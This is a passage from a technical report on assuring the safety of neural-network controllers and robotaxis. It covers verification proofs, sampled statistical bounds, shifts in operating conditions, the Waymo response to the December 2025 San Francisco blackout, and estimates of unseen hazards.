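After two steps it is 2.6 degrees, and it keeps falling towards 1.25. The aircraft never leaves the 5-degree range in which the proof about the network applies, so the argument holds however long the flight lasts. Control engineers call such a range an invariant set. If gusts could add 2.5 degrees, the error might reach 5.5 after one step, and the argument would fail even though the network had not changed.

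The calculation takes one line for a single variable, but with many variables the program has to enclose a complicated shape in a simpler, slightly larger one at every step, and the excess can build up until the enclosure contains clearly unsafe states. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich that took part in the competition, computes these enclosures for networks in closed loop, such as one controlling a car that must keep its distance from the vehicle ahead over a set period.

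Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a more general method that calculates, for every state, how close the aircraft would come to breaking a rule if the best possible controller took over from there. The states from which that controller never breaks a rule form the largest possible safe set, which a guard's designer would like to know before choosing a switching boundary. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a simple model car with five state variables (two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate). A grid with 100 points for each variable would have ten billion points, and a sixth variable would raise that to a trillion. The paper recommends the classical grid method only for systems with few variables and a known formula for the motion. For larger systems it turns to neural networks that approximate the answer, and those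 networks also need checking.

Barrier functions avoid calculating the whole set. An engineer proposes a function h that is negative wherever the aircraft breaks a rule, and then shows that the aircraft can never carry h from positive to negative. For the altitude floor in the guard example, leaving out the response delay, a suitable function is

h = altitude − 1,000 − v² ÷ 50,

with v the descent rate in feet per second. The last term is the height that the aircraft loses in a pull-up at 25 feet per second squared. During that pull-up the altitude falls at the rate v, and the height still needed falls at the same rate, so h stays constant. An aircraft that starts the pull-up with h at zero levels out at exactly 1,000 feet.

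To show that the pitch network respects the floor, the engineer only has to prove that it commands at least this pull-up whenever h is zero. A verifier can check the network's output along that boundary, so there is no need to check every possible flight. The weak point is the 25 in the formula. If a downdraught halves the pull-up, h falls even though the network commands what the proof requires.

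Proofs of this kind have so far covered only small problems. The drone problem in the table above combines a controller with a Lyapunov function, which is closely related to a barrier function and shows that the aircraft returns to steady flight. Its designers also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, because many verifiers handle sines and cosines poorly. The proof therefore applies to a drone that moves as that network predicts.

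### Bounding violations from sampled runs

A sampled guarantee needs no access to the weights. The engineer draws m starting conditions at random, runs the frozen policy from each, and counts the k runs that break a rule. The true probability of a violation is then below ε with confidence 1 − δ, where ε solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer violations if the true violation probability were ε. With no violations, the equation reduces to (1 − ε)ᵐ = δ, the zero-failure bound, so 1,000 clean runs give an upper limit on ε of 0.3% at 95% confidence. With 20 violations in 1,000 runs, the limit is 2.9%.

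Each run counts as one draw, however many readings it contains. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to control 28 simulated machines, including robot arms, a car's suspension and a Segway. They then applied the method to the transformer. Simple linear equations describe each machine, so the researchers could calculate the best possible controller and measure how much worse the transformer did.

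For each machine, they made 200 calibration runs and recorded the largest excess cost, a measure that combines deviation from the target with control effort. They then made 1,000 fresh runs of 500 steps each, varying the machine's physical parameters by up to 10%, and counted how often the excess cost was larger than the recorded value. The resulting upper limits on the probability of exceeding that value lie between 0.003 and 0.031 per machine, each at 95% confidence. If all 28 limits must hold together at 95% confidence, the highest rises to just under 0.038.

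A violation here means a run whose cost exceeded a threshold set from the transformer's own performance. For the suspension, the threshold was about five parts in a million above the optimal cost, which is near-optimal control. For the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on its end, it was 1,100% above, so the certificate guarantees that the cost will stay below twelve times the optimum in at least 98.8% of runs. The median excess was only 4.4%, so the transformer usually balanced the pole well, and the high threshold reflects its worst runs. A separate check on four of the simpler machines tested whether the state stayed inside a region fixed beforehand. Every run that started inside the region stayed there, and the few failures all started outside it. The upper bound on the failure probability was at most 0.011.

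Conformal prediction also takes its threshold from the data. The engineer gives every run a score, such as the aircraft's greatest distance from the glide path. If the largest of 1,000 scores is 40 feet, the engineer can be 95% confident that a new approach has at most a 0.3% chance of straying further. Using the second-largest score as the threshold raises that limit to 0.47%. The engineer must decide which rank to use before seeing the scores, or the 95% confidence no longer holds.

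Both methods need runs that played no part in the training. The scenario approach uses one set of runs both to design the controller and to certify it. The designer chooses the best controller that obeys the rules in all N sampled scenarios. In the classical theory, if the controller has d adjustable numbers, the probability that it breaks a rule in a new scenario is below α with confidence 1 − β provided that

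N ≥ (2 ÷ α) × (ln(1/β) + d).

For a simple controller with ten adjustable numbers, a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 2,600 scenarios. For the 4,000 weights of the pitch network, the formula gives about 800,000. It also doesn't apply to the network, because it assumes a convex design problem, in which every local optimum is a global one, and neural-network training is not convex.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. Its procedure tests a rough initial policy on every recorded scenario, adds the scenario the policy handles worst to an initially empty training set, retrains, and repeats until the policy handles every scenario outside the training set. The guarantee depends on how many scenarios the procedure picks. If 20 picks out of 1,000 are enough, the policy has handled 980 scenarios it never trained on, and the formula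 gives a limit of about 3.6% at 95% confidence. The calculation accounts for the procedure choosing its own training data, and it works for any training method.

The gain is largest when data are scarce. In one test, a simulated drone had to reach a target through gusts without hitting obstacles, and the designers had 50 recorded gust sequences. Pick-to-Learn guaranteed success in more than 64% of flights on average. An established method, which first builds a set of models certain to contain the true one, guaranteed 38%. In another test, the aim was to find the smallest region that would contain a vibrating system's final state. With 2,000 samples and 99% confidence, Pick-to-Learn produced a region that a new final state would miss at most 3.4% of the time, and the region was about 12% smaller than the one from conformal prediction. When a simulator can generate runs with little computation,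 holding some back as a test is simpler and can give a tighter limit.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) use sampling to find how large an envelope a policy can support. They begin with a small region of starting states that a traditional mathematical method certifies as safe. They train a network there, test it on random starts, add any failures to the training set, and enlarge the region each time the network passes. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a pole balanced on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone. The policies also worked on real hardware.

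Those ratios compare volumes, which grow quickly with the number of variables. A cart and pole usually has four state variables and a quadrotor twelve, and in both cases the increase amounts to about 57% more room in each direction. That is still a substantial difference, and it suggests roughly how much operating range a designer may give up for a proof. With the extra room, the designer accepts a small probability of violation instead of none.

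All these results concern runs of a fixed length, such as 500 steps. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, study what samples can show about an indefinite future without a model of the system. They conclude that strong guarantees over longer periods are generally infeasible without prior knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the system's response can change between neighbouring states. Their method certifies that, from most safe states, the system will probably still be safe one step later.

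A guarantee for one step weakens quickly over many steps. If the pitch network could leave the safe set with probability one in 10,000 at each step, at fifty steps a second it might leave every 200 seconds on average. Wu and colleagues also assume that the disturbances at successive steps are independent, but a gust that pushes the nose down at one step will often still be pushing at the next.

Sampled bounds are better suited to measuring how often a guard intervenes, which a manufacturer has to know anyway. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026), a network proposes a short plan at every step, and a guard applies the plan only if a known model predicts that it obeys all the rules. Safety comes from the guard and the model. The team uses independent test runs to bound how often the guard accepts the network's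 plans. In four simulated tasks, the guard applied between 97.2% and 99.1% of them.

### Assumptions and certification rates

| Method | What it can establish | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output proof | No input in a stated region gives a forbidden output | A list of properties that captures safety, and a correct verifier |
| Reachability analysis or barrier function | The aircraft never leaves a safe set | A model of the aircraft and limits on disturbances |
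| Test-set bound or conformal prediction | A limit on violations per run, at a stated confidence | Independent runs of a fixed length, drawn from the conditions of service |
| Scenario approach or Pick-to-Learn | The same limit, for a policy designed on the same data | The same, plus a convex design problem in the classical scenario approach |
| One-step certificate | From most safe states, the next state is probably safe | Independent disturbances at every step |

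Sampled methods rely on the repeatability assumption, and they also need a model of the aircraft when the runs come from a simulator. Curcio and colleagues draw starting states uniformly from the region, so its remotest corner is as likely as its centre. This is sensible for mapping an envelope, but the resulting percentage is a failure rate only for an aircraft whose starting states follow that distribution. Researchers have extended some of these bounds to cover limited changes in conditions, but the extended bounds are looser.

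The rates are also far above those the aircraft rules allow. A run of 500 steps lasts ten seconds for the pitch network, so a limit of 0.3% per run, the best that 1,000 runs can give, allows about one violation per flight hour. If each violation were a major failure condition, the rule would allow 10⁻⁵ per hour, and showing that would take about 108 million runs without a violation. A simulator can supply those. A catastrophic condition would take about a trillion, unless rare-event simulation, which steers the sampling towards failures, can reduce the number. Long before then, doubts about the simulator would outweigh the benefit of more runs.

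A proof doesn't rely on sampling, so in principle it can support a claim at any failure rate, including 10⁻⁹ per hour. In practice, the rate depends on how often the proof's assumptions fail. Suppose gusts exceed the half-degree limit in the pitch example once in 100,000 flight hours. Unless the manufacturer can show what the network does in such a gust, the proof supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is low enough for a major failure condition but 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic one. The proof still helps the manufacturer, because aviation has decades of records on gusts and hardly any on learned controllers.

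## Whether future operation repeats the past

An engineer can apply the zero-failure bound of 3/n to next year only if the repeatability assumption holds. Conclusions from crash records, test sets and sampled certificates also depend on this assumption. Hardly anyone believes it holds exactly, but people disagree about how far real operation departs from it and whether anyone can limit the resulting error.

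### What the formula assumes

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), written for assessors, describes a typical client who wants to run safety-critical software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The client needs to meet the third of four integrity levels in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which allows less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Showing that at 99% confidence takes 46 million hours without a relevant failure. Although the client has more than twice that many, Ladkin and Littlewood say that the claim generally fails.

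The formula treats operation as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each fail with the same probability whatever happened before, or as its continuous-time equivalent, a Poisson process. That requires four things:

- Same conditions: future inputs follow the same probability distribution as past ones.
- Independent trials: one outcome does not change the chance of the next.
- Perfect detection: the log contains every failure and no false ones.
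- Unchanged system: the software that produced the log is the software in use.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the "same" operating conditions must be identical. Some industrial software has a maintenance mode, which a technician enters with a particular combination of inputs. In that mode, the software responds to the technician and does not perform its safety function. The vendor's logs rarely cover this mode, because nobody regards it as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces the same combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the new inputs match the old ones in every other respect.

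Their other example concerns a condition that nobody had listed. A developer had tried to avoid making a program depend on GPS and assured assessors that it did not. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. However many hours it had run without failure, that record would have been little evidence of how it would behave near a jammer. A neural network may have many such weaknesses, in regions of its input space that no engineer chose.

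Taken literally, the requirement that future operation repeat the past rules out almost every prediction. For an operating system, one trial is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, and no such sequence is likely to occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood call it a mystery how anyone could show that future operation would match the past. The mathematics fits a reactor protection system better, because the system returns to the same initial state after each use. Flights fall between these two cases. The pitch network keeps no state from the previous flight, so an assessor can count each flight as one trial, but next year's flights will still differ from this year's. In practice, the assessor needs to know how much error a moderate difference causes.

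### Rain, and a limit on the error

Suppose a driving policy fails once per 100 million miles in clear weather and once per million in rain. If 5% of its miles are in rain, its overall rate in failures per million miles is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595.

The company then expands to a wetter region, and rain rises to 20% of miles:

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.208.

The failure rate is 3.5 times as high, although the network's weights and its behaviour in each kind of weather have not changed. A certifier relying on the old record would expect one failure every 17 million miles, but the controller would fail about once every five million.

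The bounded-variability assumption can limit the error. Keep p(x) and I(x) from the first section's integral for the failure rate, and write q(x) for the new profile. If no scenario has become more than k times as likely, so that q(x) ≤ k p(x) everywhere, then

new rate = ∫ I(x) q(x) dx ≤ k ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = k × old rate.

Rain became four times as likely and clear weather slightly less likely, so k is 4, and the actual 3.5-fold increase in the failure rate is within the bound. The bound holds whichever scenarios cause the failures, so it works for a black box. However, a claim that must hold after a k-fold change needs k times as many failure-free trials. For k = 4, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required for road deaths would become 1.1 billion.

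An assessor can easily get k wrong by describing conditions too coarsely. Suppose that a tenth of the rainy miles were in downpours and that every rain failure happened there, at a rate of ten per million downpour miles. In another city, rain still covers 5% of miles, but half of those miles are in downpours. An assessor who compares only the share of rainy miles would estimate k as 1, although the overall failure rate is more than four times as high.

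The bound fails for a condition missing from the record, because any finite k multiplied by a past share of zero is still zero. The assessor must then assume that the car fails on every mile involving that condition. If one mile in 100,000 next year involves something new, this assumption adds ten failures per million miles, about 170 times the original rate. Engineers can avoid it only by testing the car in the new condition or keeping the car out of it.

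Developers can also track the profile in service and test more when it changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) assigns each class of conditions a risk of s ÷ (t + 2), where s is the class's share of use and t is the number of clean tests in it. If crosswind landings are 0.3% of the pitch network's flights and the network has passed 298 tests of them, their risk is 10⁻⁵ per flight. On the windy island, where they are 3% of flights, the risk is 10⁻⁴, and the developer needs 2,998 clean tests in total to bring it back to 10⁻⁵. The developer can do this in time only if monitoring detects the shift before failures occur.

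### A worse forecast after 500 clean miles

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) gives the full calculation behind Popov's objection to a single crash rate per mile. The assessor starts with a prior distribution for the accident rate in each condition and another for the mix of conditions, then updates both with new driving data.

His example has five conditions and five identical cars, each of which drives 100 miles without an accident. The assessor had expected a tenth of the miles to be in the most dangerous condition, but a quarter of the new miles are. Multiplying his figures gives the following expected values.

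| Condition | Share of miles before | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All miles | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The clean miles improve the estimate for every condition, but the overall forecast gets 7% worse because a larger share of miles falls in the dangerous condition.

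Popov also compares his method with conservative Bayesian inference, using the assessor's confidence that the cars have at most two accidents per 1,000 miles. Before the driving, that confidence was 41%. After the 500 accident-free miles, conservative inference raises it to 54%, while his own model lowers it to 36%. If the same miles had included two accidents, conservative inference would give 0.003% and his model 34%. He concludes that the conservative method can be too optimistic after an accident-free record and too pessimistic after a few accidents to be useful.

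The comparison shows that the method is conservative only about the value of one fixed accident rate. It offers no protection if the rate changes with the mix of conditions, though an assessor could multiply by k to get that protection. The example does not show how large the problem is in practice. Popov calls his examples contrived, and they involve cars that crash every few hundred miles, whereas Waymo's have an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles. The assessor's initial opinion about the mix also carried only as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so 500 new miles easily overturned it.

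Popov's model treats the five accident rates as independent, so clean miles in clear weather don't change its estimate for rain, although the same software flaw may cause crashes in both. The single-rate model assumes the opposite, that a clean mile in any condition is equally good evidence for every condition. Popov considers that extreme less defensible and leaves models between the two to future work. His model also learns the mix of conditions from all past miles, weighted equally, so it assumes that future miles will resemble the average of those already driven. That assumption would also fail in a city entering its rainy season.

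Popov accepts that the average mix of conditions across a large fleet may be stable, but it can hide large differences between cars. In his example, one car drove 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition and another drove seven. With the same updated accident rates for each condition, the first car's expected accident rate is about 75% higher. In a 2026 keynote, he proposed that each car combine its own mix of conditions with accident rates learned from the whole fleet. That would matter most for privately owned cars, whose owners might live anywhere.

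### One blackout and 829 cars

Unlike weather, which varies from one place to another, a power outage can affect many cars in a fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, darkening the traffic signals for every Waymo there at the same time. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm its choice, and the surge of requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in traffic.

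According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the outage area and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of nearly twice per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at the substation and at a separate fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

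Suppose each of 829 cars has a one in a thousand chance of being stuck at a random moment on an ordinary day. If the cars fail independently, ten or more would be stuck together at about one moment in 50 million. This calculation doesn't apply during a blackout, when all the cars face the same condition, run the same software and share one pool of remote agents.

When many cars share a pool of remote agents, a small difficulty can become a large one. Suppose 20 agents each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. At 400 requests an hour, hardly any car waits. At 2,400, the queue grows by 1,200 requests every hour, and a car that asks for help after the first hour waits another hour. Waymo has not said how many agents it had, and according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), it declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars. Philip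 Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that what happened looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to free them in a certain order, which is hard for a company that treats each car as independent. Smith had also suggested that a bad system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits either explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also hit cellular networks, and that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake.

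Dependence between cars barely weakens the comparison of injury crashes with human drivers. It leaves the average rate unchanged but makes the count vary more. Waymo's confidence intervals assume a Poisson process, under which a count of 183 injury crashes has a standard deviation of about 14. If the crashes came in clusters of four, the standard deviation would be about 27, and the reduction relative to human drivers would lie between roughly 77% and 87%.

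For a citywide emergency, however, the relevant trials are past emergencies, and the miles driven between them hardly count. If a fleet had come through three major blackouts without trouble, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail in fewer than 63% of them, because a fleet with a 63% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting through three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Waymo says its procedure had worked in smaller outages, but that record did not predict what happened in the large one.

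Flight tests have a milder version of the problem. If the pitch network makes 1,100 clean approaches on 20 days, and whether it could have failed depends on each day's weather, the assessor has about 20 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.27% to 14%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) both extend conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests. The first lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. With those doubts included, a long clean run can turn out to be weaker evidence than it looks, and the assessor must then rule out problems in the testing that could make an unreliable system appear reliable.

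### Failures that nobody records

The blackout also tests the requirement of perfect detection. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so the crash comparison excludes it. The city's records also captured little of the trouble. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six the previous Saturday, while Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages. The agency says its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

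If the log catches only a fraction d of failures, n trials with no logged failures put the failure rate below 3/(dn) at 95% confidence, rather than below 3/n. A log that catches half the failures therefore needs twice as many trials to support the same bound. The value of d has to be estimated from evidence outside the log.

Waymo probably detects nearly all of its crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, since federal rules require it to report them and its cars' sensors record contacts. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour. Since it reports contacts that slight, it is unlikely to miss many injuries. But its comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo brakes needlessly and two cars behind it collide with each other, federal rules may require a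 report, but the comparison leaves the crash out. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is still fair, though both counts are incomplete.

### New software and old miles

After the blackout, Waymo began a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages. The update seems reasonable, but strictly it restarts the count of failure-free miles unless an assessor has reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues cite further work on using evidence from before a change to predict reliability after it.

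Waymo pools the crashes of all its releases. It says that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect Waymo's cars have had so far. For the next release, the company relies on its safety framework, under which it tests each candidate version against acceptance criteria before deployment.

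Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles that crash data can partly check whether a new software release is as safe as earlier ones. Its published mileage grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. At its long-run rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes a month. If a release on every car doubled that rate, a test with a false-alarm rate below 5% would detect the change within a month about 85% of the time. Crashes causing serious injury or death are much rarer, at about three in 271 million miles, so the same test would take five years to detect a doubling. A release that made the car slightly worse at avoiding deaths would be replaced before the change could be detected.

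Developers can also bound the effect of an update by comparing the versions directly. Suppose they run the old and new networks on the same recorded situations and find that the two behave differently on a fraction c of them. The new version can fail where the old one did not only in those situations, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + c.

When c is one in 10,000, the bound is far too loose for road deaths. But engineers can use it to find which cases to review, and each case they show to be harmless reduces c. This review is harder after retraining than after a hand-written patch, because retraining shifts every output a little and somebody has to decide which differences are too small to matter. Recorded traffic also cannot react when the new version drives differently.

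An actuarial paper by Doyeon Jang, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers. It found three versions of Waymo's system in crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. Outsiders cannot yet calculate how safe each version is, because Waymo publishes miles by place, not by version.

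### Whether the rates held in new cities

Expanding to new cities is the best available test of whether future operation repeats the past, because each new city has different roads and drivers. Waymo publishes injury-crash rates for five areas, and its mileage from December 2025 shows how the mix of cities changed over the next six months.

| Area | Share of miles to December 2025 | Share of miles added by June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
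|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40% | 23% | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 31% | 29% | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 22% | 29% | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 6% | 10% | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | None listed | 9% | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate varies by a factor of 1.7 between areas, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4. Atlanta allows a small test of whether the rate in the other four areas predicts the rate there. Those four areas together had about 0.67 Waymo injury crashes per million miles, which predicts about 5.8 over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles. The published Atlanta rate implies seven crashes, and the human benchmark predicts 56. Seven crashes are compatible with a true rate between 0.33 and 1.67 per million miles, so the prediction could be wrong by a factor of two without this test detecting it. Even the top of that range is far below the human benchmark.

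At each city's rate to date, the mix of cities in the newly added miles would produce only about 6% more injury crashes per mile than the earlier mix. Among the four older areas, Austin's share grew most, by a factor of about 1.6, so the k-fold bound would have allowed an increase of about 60%, far more than the estimated 6%. Atlanta had no share in the earlier figures, so with it included the bound would have set no limit on the increase.

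Minor crash rates transfer less well between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses all crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA, most of them minor, and holds out one city at a time. Based on the other three cities, Phoenix would be expected to have about 345 crashes over its estimated mileage, but it had 134. Models that allow cities to differ predict much better than a single pooled rate. Austin has the highest rate, at ten crashes per million miles, but part of that may come from how the paper estimates its mileage. The paper assigns Austin 6.3% of the miles, its share of the total to December, although Waymo's mileage was growing faster there than in the other cities.

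The paper also forecasts crash rates for cities not yet in its data, using a model trained to estimate how similar their streets are to those where Waymo already drives. The 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250. Boston's median forecast is 1.18, although San Francisco, the most similar city by the model's measure, had nearly seven. The forecasts lie close to the model's baseline, which excludes the large estimated effect of the main software version, so insurers should not treat them as predictions for the current cars.

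The independent IIHS study found larger differences between cities for police-reportable crashes, with about twice the reduction in Phoenix and Los Angeles as in San Francisco. A regulator can conclude from the evidence only that Waymo has kept its advantage in injury crashes in each new city so far, none of them with much snow, and that its exact rate in the next city is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

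### How aviation keeps conditions alike

Aviation rules do much to make future flights resemble past ones. Pilots fly published approach paths to surveyed runways, controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart, and crews divert if the crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limits. Manufacturers need approval to change flight-control software. These rules keep variability within bounds, whereas a robotaxi company has to handle whatever traffic the city produces. Popov makes a similar contrast with nuclear plants and railways, whose assessors routinely assume a fixed operational profile.

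A learned pitch controller would benefit from this order. An airline could record crosswinds, weights and runway lengths for every flight, calculate k for each new route and refuse those where it is too high. But the procedures do not control everything, and the FAA's conflicting figures for stall warnings show that even in aviation the starting profile can be very uncertain.

An aircraft fleet can also suffer a common-cause failure. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 dropped its nose without a command from the pilots, injuring several people on board. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. In late November it told the operators of about 6,000 aircraft to fix them before flying them again. For most, the fix was to return to an earlier version of the software. The newer version had passed through aviation's approval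 process. Aviation's advantage was that the authorities knew which aircraft had which version and could ground them within a day.

### Data that would settle the question

For road vehicles, a fair test would be for an operator to publish a forecast before entering each new city. The forecast would combine crash rates for each condition with the expected mix of conditions, and give an interval. If the actual counts fell inside the intervals in city after city, there would be some reason to trust that crash rates repeat after adjusting for conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* estimates that about twelve cities would be enough to show whether its measure of similarity helps. Crash reports already exist for 13 places, but Waymo publishes mileage for only five.

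The operator would also have to publish its mileage by weather, hour, road type and software version. IIHS considers the current federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. To assess dependent failures, regulators need the time, place and length of each stoppage. San Francisco has asked the state for these records, but SFMTA says Waymo's confidentiality claims prevent the city from seeing them. SFMTA also wants operators to rehearse emergencies with the city, which would add trials of events that are too rare in ordinary driving to provide enough data.

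Aircraft losses are too rare to test forecasts against, but a manufacturer could forecast how often hard landings or takeovers by a guard will happen on each new route and compare the forecast with the flights. Accurate forecasts would show that the manufacturer understands how conditions affect the network in ordinary operation. They would not reveal a condition that has not yet occurred on any route.

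## Whether the hazardous conditions can all be found

Engineers rely on hazard analysis to cover conditions that no route has yet produced, but they can analyse only conditions that somebody has imagined or a vehicle has already met. Declaring an operating envelope helps only if the system, or someone monitoring it, detects when it has left the envelope. A certifier therefore needs to know how much of the danger comes from conditions that nobody has described.

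### Why fixing each surprise may barely help

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary self-driving cars. Both meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles, and their developers drive a billion test miles and fix every surprise they see. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
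|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Practically no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing lowers the car's rate of surprises by 1%, and halving the rate would take 69 billion miles. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that rare events, each negligible alone, together make up much of the risk.

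He expects public roads to behave this way partly because ordinary things can combine in many ways. Koopman's essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they go together. A thousand ordinary features make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

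Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the industry's standards on similar grounds. The standards emphasise hazards that engineers have identified, while a driverless car has to cope with an open world.

The heavy tail only slightly weakens the argument from the operating record, since a crash counts whether or not anyone had listed its cause. It does more to weaken the expectation that engineers can lower the rate by finding hazards and fixing them one at a time. That expectation matters most in aviation, where nobody can measure the combined rate at the levels the rules require.

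### Narrowing the domain and widening it again

The usual reply is that the developer chooses where the system operates. A shuttle that follows one route at 20 km/h meets far fewer combinations of conditions than a taxi that goes anywhere in a city. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* presents the ODD as a way to limit what a safety case must cover and to release a system in steps, provided that the developer has a strategy to keep the vehicle inside it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, but that conventional testing has always had to cover its essential scenarios without a complete list.

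Engineers can derive the limits of the operating domain from the hazard analysis. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, did this for automated valet parking. They started from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, traced it to measurable conditions such as fog, rain, light and speed, and had a program refine the limits from simulated runs. The paper's rules need checking because two of them, as printed, overlap, so a car doing 60 km/h in dim light and light rain is both inside and outside the domain.

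Stepwise release can expose common hazards quickly, but rare ones can take far longer to find. Suppose a company opens freeways to its cars. Ten kinds of surprise each occur once per million miles, and 10,000 other kinds each occur once per ten billion miles, so the cars would meet 11 surprises per million miles. A pilot of five million miles with safety drivers will almost certainly reveal the ten common kinds, and fixing them removes 91% of the surprises. One surprise per million miles remains, and halving that rate takes another seven billion miles.

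Early fixes can therefore work very well even if the list of hazardous conditions is never complete. The disagreement is about how large the remaining risk is and whether the public can accept it. If one in ten of the remaining surprises injured somebody, the cars would have 0.1 injury crashes per million miles from these surprises, against the human benchmark of 3.77. A taxi company could defend that rate, but an airliner maker could not, because its limit for each catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

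### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate the unseen part from how often they see things only once. The statistician I. J. Good published the rule in 1953, drawing on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n observations include f₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n.

This is because an observation would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appears exactly once in the record. There are f₁ such observations out of n, so f₁/n is a fair estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

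Suppose test drivers record 10,000 unusual situations and sort them by kind, and 40 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 40 in 10,000, or one in 250. If a fleet meets 50 unusual situations a day, it meets a new kind roughly every five days.

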